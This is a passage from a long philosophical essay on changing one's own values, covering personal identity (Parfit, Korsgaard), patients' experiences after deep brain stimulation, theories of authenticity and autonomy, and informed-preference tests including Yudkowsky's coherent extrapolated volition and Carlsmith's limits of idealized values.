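The people most certain of their values would probably fix them first. Doubters would stay open to change, so some of them would later become certain and fix their values too, but nobody who had done so would become open again. If 1% of the people still open fixed their values each year, 63% of the original group would have done so after a century, even though almost everyone still open preferred to wait in any given year.

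Values can also drift first and then become permanent. If a society's values take random steps of size 1 and have a 1% chance of becoming permanent at each step, they will drift for about 100 steps on average and typically stop about 10 units from where they started. Dearnaley similarly expects values to drift until they reach a state that holds them there. The society would then have lost its original values and its ability to recover them.

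A limit like Gandhi's is a compromise that lets values change within a range. But someone has to choose the range early, using values that may be mistaken. A range wide enough to let people correct a serious error also lets them make one. If the slave owner had limited his descendants to 5 points from his own views, they might have treated their slaves slightly better, but they would never have freed them.

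## Whether the changed person is the one whose values count

A slave owner who fixes his family's values decides what other people will care about. Someone who drastically alters their own values might be doing the same without noticing. If a large enough change replaces one person with another, the novelist who takes the gardening pill ends her own life early rather than choosing a new life for herself, and a different person who likes gardening gets her house, her savings and her body.

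Whether the gardener is the same person as the novelist affects how much each one's preferences should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* gives two reasons why identity seems to matter. People can be responsible for a past act only if they did it, and they have a special reason to care about a future person only if they will be that person. If the gardener is somebody else, her contentment gives the novelist no more reason to take the pill than any other gardener's would. But the novelist can't dismiss the gardener's preferences as a stranger's if they are the same person.

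"The same person" has two meanings. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, distinguishes numerical identity, which is being the same individual over time, from narrative identity, which concerns the beliefs, values and traits that make someone who they are. A man who says prison made him a different person can still expect to collect his old pension, because only his narrative identity has changed. One common theory of numerical identity holds that people are human animals and exist as long as the animal lives, so a pill could not replace someone with a different person unless it killed them. Psychological theories of numerical identity leave more room for replacement.

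### Connections that come in degrees

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that a person's existence consists of a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events, with no further fact beyond these. He compares people to clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If the rules don't settle whether it is the same club, there is nothing left to find out, and people may describe it either way. Parfit calls such questions empty, and he thinks "Will that person be me?" can be empty too.

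In his view, what matters is not identity itself but how a person's mental life at one time is related to their mental life at another. Two relations are involved:

- Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. It comes in degrees.
- Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 70 may remember nothing of being 10, but the chain is unbroken if each day she was strongly connected to the day before.

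A person's psychological connections from one day to the next are strong if there are at least half as many as nearly every actual person has.

Invented numbers show how the two relations can differ. Suppose the novelist loses 5% of her remaining links to her present self every year. After 14 years she has just under half of them, and after 40 years about 13%. The chain never breaks, because she loses very little on any one day. A pill that removed 87% of the links overnight would break the chain, although it would leave her as closely connected to her present self as 40 years of gradual loss would. A psychological theory can therefore count a sudden change as the end of a person but a gradual change of the same size as growing older.

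Few edits would come close to breaking enough psychological connections to threaten numerical identity. A pill that affected only the novelist's interest in gardening and writing would leave her memories, her friendships and most of her habits in place. Pugh likewise thinks brain stimulation is very unlikely to break enough of these connections.

Parfit's view still has consequences for smaller changes, because he thinks the degree of connectedness itself matters. He imagines a 90-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20. Parfit thinks this man may no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him to the youth who did it. By similar reasoning, the novelist might reasonably care less about a gardener who shares few of her concerns than about herself next week. It would make no difference whether a pill or 40 years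 of ordinary life had weakened the links, since Parfit holds that any cause will do.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, quotes a passage from Proust that fits the example of the pill that makes someone stop caring about a friend. The narrator dreads a future without the people he loves, and he dreads even more that he will not mind their absence. He describes that indifference as a real death of the self, after which a different self takes over.

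### The young Russian

In one of Parfit's examples, a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only he can revoke, with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent, even if he asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

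The person who received a promise can normally release the other from it, unless something clouds their judgement, as when a smoker who asked a friend never to give him cigarettes begs for one. The middle-aged nobleman is calm, so this exception doesn't apply to him. The wording of a promise also can't prevent a release. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit concludes that the wife can think herself bound only if, in some sense, the man now asking is not the man she promised. He finds that plausible. She loves the young man she married, and she can be loyal to him as a widow might be to a dead husband. On this view, her promise to the earlier self still binds her because the later self can't release her from it.

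Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's principles against this conclusion. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man gave away someone else's inheritance, but if he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck also points out that the wife may have changed so much over the same twenty years that the promise, and perhaps her wedding vows, no longer bind her. Alternatively, if losing one's ideals is like dying, she is already a widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

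The point about the inheritance is the most damaging. Calling the young man's act a gift rather than a promise doesn't answer it, because a gift also has to come out of the giver's own property. Beck adds that the older man has lost his ideals but kept some of his memories, traits and projects, and that his wife made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him. That seems right, so he still has some claim to release her.

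Parfit is aware that people can abuse talk of past selves. Nobody would accept a man's claim that a past self committed the bank robbery he carried out this morning. But Parfit thinks the wife's belief that her young husband is gone can be sincere, and that she can't choose to stop believing it. If people could easily alter their values, more of them might want a guardian like her, but they would have more trouble finding one because the guardian's values would be just as easy to alter.

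### One body and one life

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, sets Parfit's metaphysics aside and argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time:

1. A person has many conflicting desires but only one body to act with. If the two halves of someone's brain sent contradictory orders to their limbs, they would achieve nothing, so they have to settle on one course.
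2. In deciding, people don't just wait to see which desire is strongest. They think of themselves as choosing between their desires for reasons.
3. Most of what they choose takes time. Someone who takes up a career or starts a family is already relying on a later self to carry on with it.

Korsgaard concludes that people are each one person because they have one life to lead, rather than the other way around. Parfit compares a person to a nation, whose existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which exists only where the citizens have set up a way of making decisions together.

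Her argument gives the middle-aged Russian more authority than Parfit does. The young man's plan to give away land that he won't own for several years already treats the future owner as himself. When that time comes, the middle-aged man is the agent who has to decide. But he also owes something to the old plan, because it was his. Similarly, a new government may repeal its predecessor's laws, but it is still responsible for the country's debts. The need to act as one person doesn't determine how much an agent owes to his earlier aims.

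Korsgaard also thinks that some psychological links matter more than others. A belief someone has examined and endorsed is more truly theirs than one they have merely held since childhood. For the same reason, people can change drastically and remain themselves, as long as they bring about the change themselves. She notes that philosophers' stories about altered characters often involve mad surgeons, and suggests that readers might react differently if the patient had ordered the operation. If she could overcome her own cowardice by surgery or medication, she might prefer that to long practice. The method wouldn't matter as long as the wish for courage was really hers and the result was real courage.

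On Korsgaard's account, deliberate self-alteration is therefore the change that least threatens identity. The novelist is still herself if she chooses to take the pill, but may not be if a rival slips it into her tea. But people often choose only part of a change. Someone who takes a drug for anxiety and becomes less kind has chosen the drug but not the loss of kindness. In value drift, a person may choose every step without choosing the overall change. Korsgaard leaves open what to say about people transformed by tragedy or trauma. Others reject her approach altogether. In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Anomaly (2008) argues that Kantian replies to Parfit of this kind fail.

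### Whether a good story is enough

The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as stories. Pugh describes two constraints on these stories. The person must be able to explain why their story goes as it does, and it must fit the facts about people and the world. Suppose the older Russian says that he ran the estate for ten years and came to believe that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders. If that is true, giving up his plan belongs to the same life story, and he can speak for the young man as well as for himself. If he can't say why he stopped caring, the story has a gap, and his wife has more reason to think that something happened to him.

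Sudden changes are harder to fit into the story of a person's life. Schechtman thinks deep brain stimulation can threaten narrative identity because patients may find themselves with new motives that they can explain only by pointing to the device. Françoise Baylis replies that agreeing to the treatment is itself an explanation. Her reply applies even more easily to self-alteration, since the gardener can say that she loves gardening because she took a pill to make herself love it. That would be true, but it explains only where the love came from, not what she sees in gardening.

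*Becoming more oneself?* (De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) objects that almost any change could fit some plausible story. A patient who has become unusually talkative might call this a side effect of the electrical stimulation or say it is who he really is, and both accounts may fit the facts. His doctor has to know which to believe, because a side effect is a reason to adjust the device.

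### Commitments made in advance

People who expect their preferences to change can try to restrict their later choices in advance. Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) starts with someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that, once logged on, they will want to stay for thirty, so they install an app that logs them off after five. Many philosophers think that taking away an option somebody would have chosen reduces their autonomy, meaning their ability to direct their own life. The app reduces the autonomy of the self who is online if each successive self has its own, but using it may be an exercise of autonomy if autonomy belongs to the whole person.

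Most people would side with whoever installed the app, probably because the wish to stay online disappears within the hour and the person is then glad of the limit. The Russian's new preferences don't disappear, so no later self will be grateful to the young man. Pettigrew, who elsewhere proposes combining the preferences of all of a person's selves, raises these problems without claiming to solve them.

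Asking the later self for approval doesn't work either. Pettigrew imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child, and that his government changes his mind with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child and is glad when he learns what the government did. By a well-known test, influencing people in this way is acceptable if they approve afterwards, once they know how it was done. The government passes this test, though it plainly overrode his autonomy, and so would a pill that made its users grateful for having taken it.

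The problem arises in medicine with advance directives, in which people say how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. If a person is a human animal, the patient is the person who signed the directive. On a psychological theory of identity, someone with very severe dementia may no longer be that person, and an instruction to withhold treatment could harm someone who never agreed to it. Pugh criticises the reply that directives benefit patients by letting them exercise their autonomy, because it assumes that the signer and the patient are the same person, which is the point in dispute.

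In 2004, the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who had to make such a decision in real life. Brain stimulation let him move, but it also made him manic and unable to make competent decisions, and medication didn't control the mania. With the stimulator off, he was clear-headed and competent to decide, but severely disabled. He could live in a psychiatric hospital with stimulation or in a nursing home without it. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, and he chose stimulation and the psychiatric hospital.

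If they had asked him while he was manic, he might well have given the same answer, but it would have been worth much less, because the treatment was also affecting his judgement of it. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, point out that patients receiving deep brain stimulation normally face this problem. A drug wears off, so people often decide whether to take the next dose when they feel little of the last one, but stimulation continues until someone turns it down, so patients usually judge it while they are under its influence.

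Even with the stimulator off, the Dutch patient wasn't a neutral judge, since a man who can hardly move has a strong motive to accept almost anything else. But he understood both conditions and could weigh them. Unlike the Russian, who used his authority to restrain a later self he distrusted, he used his to hand over to a later self who would be unfit to decide. His doctors could at least switch the device off and ask him again, whereas a permanent edit would leave no unaltered person to ask.

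### Which changes seem to replace a person

Parfit counts memories, intentions and traits of character among the links, but most people seem to give moral traits more weight than the rest. In 2014, the psychologists Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine someone who had lost or changed part of their mind, for instance through a brain transplant or a pill. People thought a change in moral traits did more to make someone a different person than memory loss or a change in other aspects of personality.

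In 2015, Strohminger and Nichols reported on 248 people who had a relative with a neurodegenerative disease. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often affects how people treat others, were the most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else. Relatives of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly attacks movement, were the least likely, and relatives of Alzheimer's patients were in between. Changes in the patient's moral traits were the best predictor of this feeling, while memory loss was a weak one.

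The direction of a change also influences these judgements. The philosopher Kevin Tobia (2015) tested this with two versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his skull. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel, and others about a cruel man who became kind. Those who read that he became cruel were more inclined to say he was no longer the same man.

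This asymmetry is a good reason not to treat such judgements as a guide to what identity is. The two versions describe the same change in opposite directions, so they break equally many of Parfit's links and differ only in whether the reader approves. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) cites research in which people tended to see good traits, especially moral ones, as belonging to someone's true self. A reader who thinks this way will see an improved Gage as a man whose real character has come out. But someone's deepest traits might be bad, and the fact that people judge this way doesn't show that they are right. People may also be speaking loosely, as when a woman says that her husband with dementia is no longer the man she married but still visits him as her husband.

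The Russian example may be persuasive partly for the same reason. Suppose the young nobleman had been proud of owning serfs and had made his wife promise never to let him free them. In middle age he becomes ashamed and asks her to let him do it. Few readers would think she must keep her promise to the young man. If people judge which self is the real one partly by which has the better values, they can't then use that judgement to decide whose values should count.

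### Patients who felt more like themselves

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder face these questions after brain stimulation, because many of them want the treatment to change how they think and act. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 such patients between 6 and 91 months after surgery. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, and four felt they hadn't changed. One woman felt less like herself overall. She had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this wasn't like her.

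Most of the changes were in how patients behaved. They went to birthday parties, made jokes, or said aloud what they had only thought before. As far as they could tell, their opinions and values mostly stayed the same. This helps explain why some patients said they had become a different person and others said they hadn't, although they seemed to be describing much the same change.

Twelve of the 18 patients had wondered how to tell which changes were really theirs. They most often compared themselves with how they had been before the illness, which was difficult for those who had been ill since childhood. Some asked whether their relatives still recognised them. One judged whether a change was really hers by how pleased she was with it, but others treated these as separate questions. Janet (de Haan and colleagues changed all the names) had lost friends because she now spoke her mind and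 took less interest in other people. She disliked this, but thought it was who she really was and that her disorder had made her adapt too much to others.

Adrian, the patient who became devoted to Johnny Cash, had been ill since he was 13. He believed he was becoming the man he would have been without the disorder, and he noticed some of his father's habits in himself. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but she felt he wasn't the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he annoyed people. When his doctors tried other settings, his compulsions came back at once.

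Neither of them can settle the matter. Adrian's wife can compare him before and after the operation, but she doesn't know what he would have been like without the disorder. Adrian doesn't know either, and the current may affect how he sees himself. De Haan and colleagues mention a study of 40 Parkinson's patients in which relatives noticed an increase in impulsiveness that the patients themselves didn't report. Such disagreements are common. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, reviewed 77 works and found that families often mourn familiar traits when patients feel liberated.

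The interviews are better evidence of how patients make sense of a change than of how often stimulation causes one. De Haan and colleagues deliberately chose people with varied experiences, and the patients also received behavioural therapy. The wider evidence is limited too. Pugh and colleagues report that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies in an earlier review gave significant support for a link between stimulation and changes in personality or the self. Of the 77 works in Shaw and colleagues' review, 65 were opinion pieces, commentaries or literature reviews.

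### Authenticity over time

Janet and Adrian were asking about authenticity, which roughly means living in accordance with one's true self. Philosophers disagree about what that self is and how to recognise it:

- On essentialist views, people have a more or less fixed core that they can discover but not choose.
- Harry Frankfurt thinks that a desire is someone's own if they endorse it wholeheartedly. David DeGrazia holds that people can create themselves authentically if they do so honestly and autonomously, which rules out influences they would reject on careful reflection.
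- Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill think that authenticity concerns a person at a particular time and doesn't depend on their history. A woman who has had obsessions for decades may be truer to herself without them, even though they have dominated her life story.

Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that Frankfurt and DeGrazia offer little help to someone who is torn between desires. If a patient wants to know which desires are really hers so that she can decide which to endorse, it doesn't help to tell her that whichever she endorses will be hers.

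Pugh and colleagues try to combine discovery with choice. In their account, the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together in a person's character, and these usually last because they support one another. A change is authentic if the person can make sense of it in terms of another value that they hold throughout the change. Their example is Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, and this moves him only because he already thinks such a death would be bad. They compare the process to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank as long as they have others to stand on.

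This lets Erler and Hope's patient examine how a desire fits with the rest of what she has cared about over the years. It also distinguishes self-alterations that look alike at the moment of choice. The man who, in a rage, edits away his love for his brother may endorse the edit wholeheartedly that evening, but it conflicts with most of what he has valued for years. The runner's new enjoyment of exercise fits with a long-standing concern for health.

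Pugh and colleagues think it is worse for treatment to distort a person's values than to distort their traits. They describe a 70-year-old man whose stimulation gave him sexual urges that he disliked and couldn't control. Because his values were intact, he could still decide whether relief from Parkinson's was worth it. If stimulation instead makes a patient apathetic, she may agree to continue because she no longer cares what it does to her. They would give her agreement less weight, especially if she says something different when the stimulation is off. They therefore give authority to whichever preferences fit the person's lasting values, whether those preferences came before or after the change.

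The coherence account of authenticity has trouble when someone has two sets of values that are each coherent. A person with anorexia may have one outlook built around thinness and another built around health and family, and each will seem right when judged by its own values. Pugh and colleagues admit that they have no easy answer. They also accept that people may eventually replace many or even all of their values, one at a time, so a long series of changes can be authentic at every step and still leave someone with values they would once have hated.

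A value can be authentic without being good. Someone who has had anorexia for many years may have shaped her whole character around staying thin, and Pugh and colleagues allow that this value can be authentically hers. A doctor who wants her to value something else needs a better reason than the claim that the value is a symptom of her illness and not really her own.

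## How to tell a good change of values from a bad one

Like the doctor treating anorexia, anyone deciding whether to alter their own values needs some reason to think the new values would be better. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling good changes from bad ones. Most of these tests depend on who approves of the change, how it came about, or what the person would want if they knew more, rather than on a ranking of the values themselves.

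### Approval beforehand

By the simplest test, a change is good if the person approves of it in advance, knowing what it will do. Gandhi relies on this test when he refuses the pill. It also works well for a student whose new friends plan to draw her into a cult. If she knew she would revere its leader within a year, she would be horrified, and her later devotion wouldn't make the change acceptable.

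The test fails for changes that people can't appreciate until they have made them. A nine-year-old boy who finds kissing disgusting would reject the preferences of a teenager. Pettigrew points out that he himself doesn't now endorse the preferences he would have as a father. If a preference were someone's own only when an earlier self had endorsed it, many contented parents would be living by preferences that weren't theirs. Pettigrew makes a similar objection to "resolute choice", the rule that a person should adopt whichever plan looks best now and then follow it exactly. Under that rule, someone who planned their whole life at 18 could never rationally act on a preference they formed at 30.

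A person can also approve of a process without approving of a particular result. People who go to university accept that it may change their values, because they trust reading and argument. A test based on approval of the process allows for growth, but it can also count a bad change as good, since the student might willingly go on the cult's weekend retreat to broaden her mind. To distinguish the retreat from the university, she needs a view about which processes deserve her trust.

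### Approval afterwards

Another test is whether the person approves once the change has happened and they know how it came about. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a version of this test to nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A government might put a flu jab at the top of a list because people tend to choose whatever comes first. A man who didn't much care has the jab, learns why it was listed first, and doesn't mind. His approval is some evidence in the nudge's favour because the jab hasn't changed the standards he uses to judge it.

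But a change that causes people to approve of it will always pass a test based on their later approval. The imaginary government's secret campaign to make Pettigrew adopt a child passed for this reason. Sunstein has raised this problem in work with L. A. Paul. In such cases, regret is better evidence than approval. If a pill makes nearly all its users love their new lives, one more happy user is little evidence that taking it was a good idea. A user who regrets taking it is stronger evidence that it was a bad idea, because they reached that view despite the pill's effect.

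Requiring approval both before and after a change would rule out the government's manipulation, but also the change in every parent who had dreaded having a child and is now glad of it. It would still allow the change in the woman who came to see nothing wrong with lying, because she approved of each small step before and after she took it.

### The fox and the grapes

In a fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes out of reach and tells himself they are too sour to eat. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter from his 1983 book of the same name, uses the fable to introduce adaptive preferences and to criticize the utilitarian idea that a society should aim to satisfy people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes is no loss to him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preferences can't justify keeping them from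 him.

As Enoch explains in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Elster reserves the term "adaptive preference" for adjustments that people make unconsciously. He calls deliberate adjustment "character planning" and thinks it fits better with autonomy. For example, a man who can't afford to travel might set out to enjoy the woods near his home, without persuading himself that Venice is ugly. Serge-Christophe Kolm, quoted in an epigraph to Elster's chapter, makes the same contrast. He says the fox in the fable would have been a good Buddhist if he had given up his desire for the grapes, but he deceived himself about them instead.

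Under the test Elster's contrast gives, a change is suspect if the person's wants shrank to fit their options without their noticing. This is the right result for the fox, but the test is too strict in general. Enoch notes that unnoticed causes help shape many, perhaps all, of people's preferences, and most of these preferences are harmless. The test may also be too lenient when change is easy. People who take a pill to alter their preferences know they are doing it, so nearly every self-alteration would pass, including that of a slave who took a pill to enjoy obeying.

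### When adapting is reasonable

Enoch also thinks that philosophers find adaptive preferences where there are none. He imagines a teenager who would rather be a composer than a philosopher, and a philosopher than a lawyer. She discovers that she has too little talent for music, so she chooses philosophy, but her ranking hasn't changed. She has an adaptive preference only if she comes to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would choose it even if she could become a great composer.

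People can be content with their situation without having adapted their preferences to it. Enoch cites research on patients with permanent colostomies, who are happier than they expected to be but would still prefer not to have a colostomy.

Real adaptation can be sensible too. The teenager may have a better life if she comes to love philosophy most, and someone living under oppression may need to believe that they want the best option available. Enoch thinks such changes look irrational because of the kind of reason behind them. If somebody offers you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the teenager has found that continuing to long for music would make her miserable, but she has learned nothing new about the merits of philosophy or music. Enoch concludes that her new preference is irrational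 in one respect but may still be worth having, and may be no less her own.

People who deliberately change their own preferences usually have reasons of this kind. Someone who takes up running in order to learn to enjoy it wants the enjoyment for its benefits, and hasn't yet found anything enjoyable about running. If such reasons were enough to make a change bad, the runner's change would be bad as well as the fox's.

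### A history the person would accept

John Christman's account of autonomy examines the process in more detail. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, Christman began with Harry Frankfurt's and Gerald Dworkin's theories of higher-order desires and added the history of how a person acquired a desire. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, discusses an early version, which has three conditions:

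1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire when they attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
3. The reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose a man learns that a hypnotist gave him his craving for a brand of whisky. If he would have resisted the suggestion had he noticed it, the craving isn't autonomous, no matter how much he now enjoys the whisky. A colleague's taste for the same whisky is autonomous if he picked it up from his grandfather and doesn't mind that he did.

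Enoch's counterexample is a woman who grew up in a very conservative society, where women go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She starves herself, approves of doing so, and has no higher-order desire to rebel. A test that depends entirely on her own attitudes must count her as autonomous once oppression has shaped those attitudes thoroughly enough. Enoch finds this unacceptable because her approval seems to make her less free. A defender of Christman could reply that her upbringing must have inhibited her reflection. That is probably true of many women in her position, but the reply wouldn't cover a woman who had thought hard about the custom and still believed in it.

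Mikhail Valdman proposes ignoring how a desire began. On his view, a desire is autonomous if the person has made it their own by deliberating and deciding that it is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History* objects that requiring either a proper origin or this kind of deliberation demands too much, since many autonomous desires lack one or both. For example, a woman may never have deliberated about whether to keep loving her sister, but it would be odd to say that the love isn't hers.

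### What a better informed person would want

A different approach is to ask what the person would want if they had all the relevant information. As the philosopher Dale Dorsey describes the general idea, a person's good depends on what they would desire with, for example, full information or full experience, rather than on what they desire now.

Richard Brandt gave an influential version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly calling to mind all the relevant facts. A man who hates dogs because one bit him when he was four might lose the aversion if he kept reminding himself how few dogs bite. But vivid information can also destroy a desire that has nothing wrong with it. Allan Gibbard has suggested that someone who vividly pictured other people's insides might no longer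 enjoy dining in company.

Peter Railton's version, from 1986, treats the informed person as an adviser. In his example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. For self-alteration, the test is whether a fully informed version of you would want you, as you are, to make the change. The man who is about to edit away his love for his brother fails the test, because his adviser knows how he will feel on most other days. Reluctant parents may pass, because their advisers know what it is like to love the child.

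This adviser would have to know what every life open to the person is like, and in 1994 David Sobel argued that no one could. Since descriptions can't convey every experience, the adviser would have to live each life in turn. If she remembers the earlier lives, she can't experience village life as someone who has known nothing else would. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has to compare lives she judged by different standards as she lived them. Sobel also worried that an adviser who had had such rich experience might think an ordinary life hardly worth living, much as people now might think of life after severe brain damage.

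Connie Rosati added in 1995 that appreciating a life takes a particular character. A cautious person and a reckless one notice and enjoy different things, and nobody can be fully both at once. An adviser who could be both would be so unlike the actual person that the person might reasonably ask why the adviser's opinion should count.

These objections are strong against the claim that one viewpoint can rank all possible lives, but they matter less when the lives are similar. For example, someone deciding whether to care slightly more about exercise can imagine both outcomes quite well. The test is therefore more reliable for small changes than for large ones, where people most need advice.

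### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, combines full information with several other improvements and applies them to everyone at once. He was looking for a goal to give an extremely powerful AI system, and proposed that it should first work out what humanity would want under better conditions. He calls the result humanity's extrapolated volition and defines it in a series of clauses, which he explains mostly through an imaginary man called Fred:

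- "Knew more". Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would ask for B if he knew.
- "Thought faster". This covers conclusions that people would reach with more time or intelligence. Someone with an elaborate plan for getting a banana might find a much simpler one after another week's thought.
- "Were more the people we wished we were". Fred wants to kill Steve. He says this is to protect others, but really he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, as he hopes it will, the thought of the murder would horrify him, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition.
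- "Had grown up farther together". The prediction has to include how people would influence one another, and not treat each person as if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell.
- "Converges rather than diverges". Where humanity's future wishes depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI system should keep the options open.
- "Cohere rather than interfere". The system should look for strong agreement between people, and not just count votes. A firm, consistent wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.
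- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". People's own wishes determine which of their desires the prediction takes into account.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

Yudkowsky also describes three problems that can make a prediction of someone's future wishes less trustworthy. "Spread" means the wishes are hard to predict. "Muddle" means they contradict one another, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" means the predicted wishes would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

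The further a prediction reaches, the more Yudkowsky would restrict it to warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far more advanced future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He regards these rules as provisional, but they suggest a sensible policy for self-alteration. People could take a forecast of regret seriously even if they don't fully understand it, and require much more before acting on a forecast of delight. He suspects that if altering oneself were routine, people would see a change they could have predicted they'd regret as a plain mistake, like choosing the wrong box.

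Yudkowsky's method deals well with Fred's hatred because Fred already rejects it. It is less helpful when someone hasn't decided what kind of person to be, since hundreds of other choices may depend on that decision. Yudkowsky also accepts that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, and hopes that people's extrapolated wishes could help choose between them. He is much more cautious about what friends should do for one another. He thinks a person shouldn't act on a guess about a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good.

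### When reasonable procedures disagree

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that no procedure for ideal reflection can settle everything. He imagines a robot that wants only paperclips, with this goal written in one place in its program. Its designers could give it more knowledge and check that the goal was still there. People's values are instead spread across a tangle of feelings, habits and principles, which ideal reflection is supposed to make coherent. On this view, a person's real values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it preserved them.

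Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. If her ideal reflection includes reading it, she will become an egoist and believe that the book opened her eyes; if not, she will remain an altruist and believe that she escaped brainwashing. Distrusting any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as a speaker who could persuade her of anything, might not rule out the novel, which might work only because of what it says. That test would also count against people's love for the town they grew up in, which is hardly illegitimate even though they would have come to love whichever town it was.

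Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure:

- By the facts alone. Full information seems neutral, but the order in which someone learns things may affect where they end up. Facts also can't determine how much weight a person should give to a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition.
- By the person's present preferences about how to reflect. These may conflict too, and they may be mistaken. A zealot might prefer to fix his beliefs before hearing any objections.
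- By the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. A brainwashed person may also endorse the brainwashing.

Joe Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with full information, who might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold it all. This version shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between countless tiny mirrors. It tells him that this is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether the enlarged one has understood something precious or has become alien to him.

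All reasonable procedures might converge. Even if they didn't, most might rule out some of the same outcomes. Carlsmith doubts that many of his ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and if he is right, he would be making a mistake by doing it. This partial overlap could be enough to identify many bad changes, including most that people make in a rage. Where reasonable procedures give different answers, he thinks the person has to choose, and partly creates their values by choosing. He compares this to existentialism and says he hasn't fully worked it out.

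Carlsmith even thinks that people may reject a result on which all the procedures agree. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend needn't obey such a self. This answer helps the friend, but it also allows the zealot to reject any ideal self who has doubts. If people may overrule every procedure, they can use the test as a guide, but it can't show that they have chosen badly.

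### Standards that don't depend on preferences

On the alternative view, some things are good or bad whatever anyone prefers. If health, friendship, knowledge and fair treatment are good in this way, a change is good when it brings someone's values closer to them. This view easily explains why the preference of the woman who starves herself is bad for her and unfair to her, however completely she endorses it. It also explains how a former slave owner who came to think slavery wrong could be right, rather than just hold different values than before. And it gives people a reason to trust the approval of some of their later selves and not others.

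People who judge changes of values by objective standards have to show that such standards exist. Enoch has written a book arguing that they do, while the theories that Carlsmith examines begin by rejecting them. Defenders also have to explain how people could know the standards, since a mistaken one can be used to justify cruelty. In the mid-twentieth century, some doctors gave gay men electric shocks to change whom they desired, confident that they were making their patients' desires healthier. The doctors' mistake doesn't rule out a true standard, but it is a strong reason not to let anyone impose their own standard on others.

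It is also hard to see how something could be good for a person who would never care about it, even after full reflection. Railton found such an idea of a person's good intolerably alienated. His objection is persuasive about music or mountaineering but weaker against moral standards, because cruelty is bad for its victims whether or not the person inflicting it could ever come to care.

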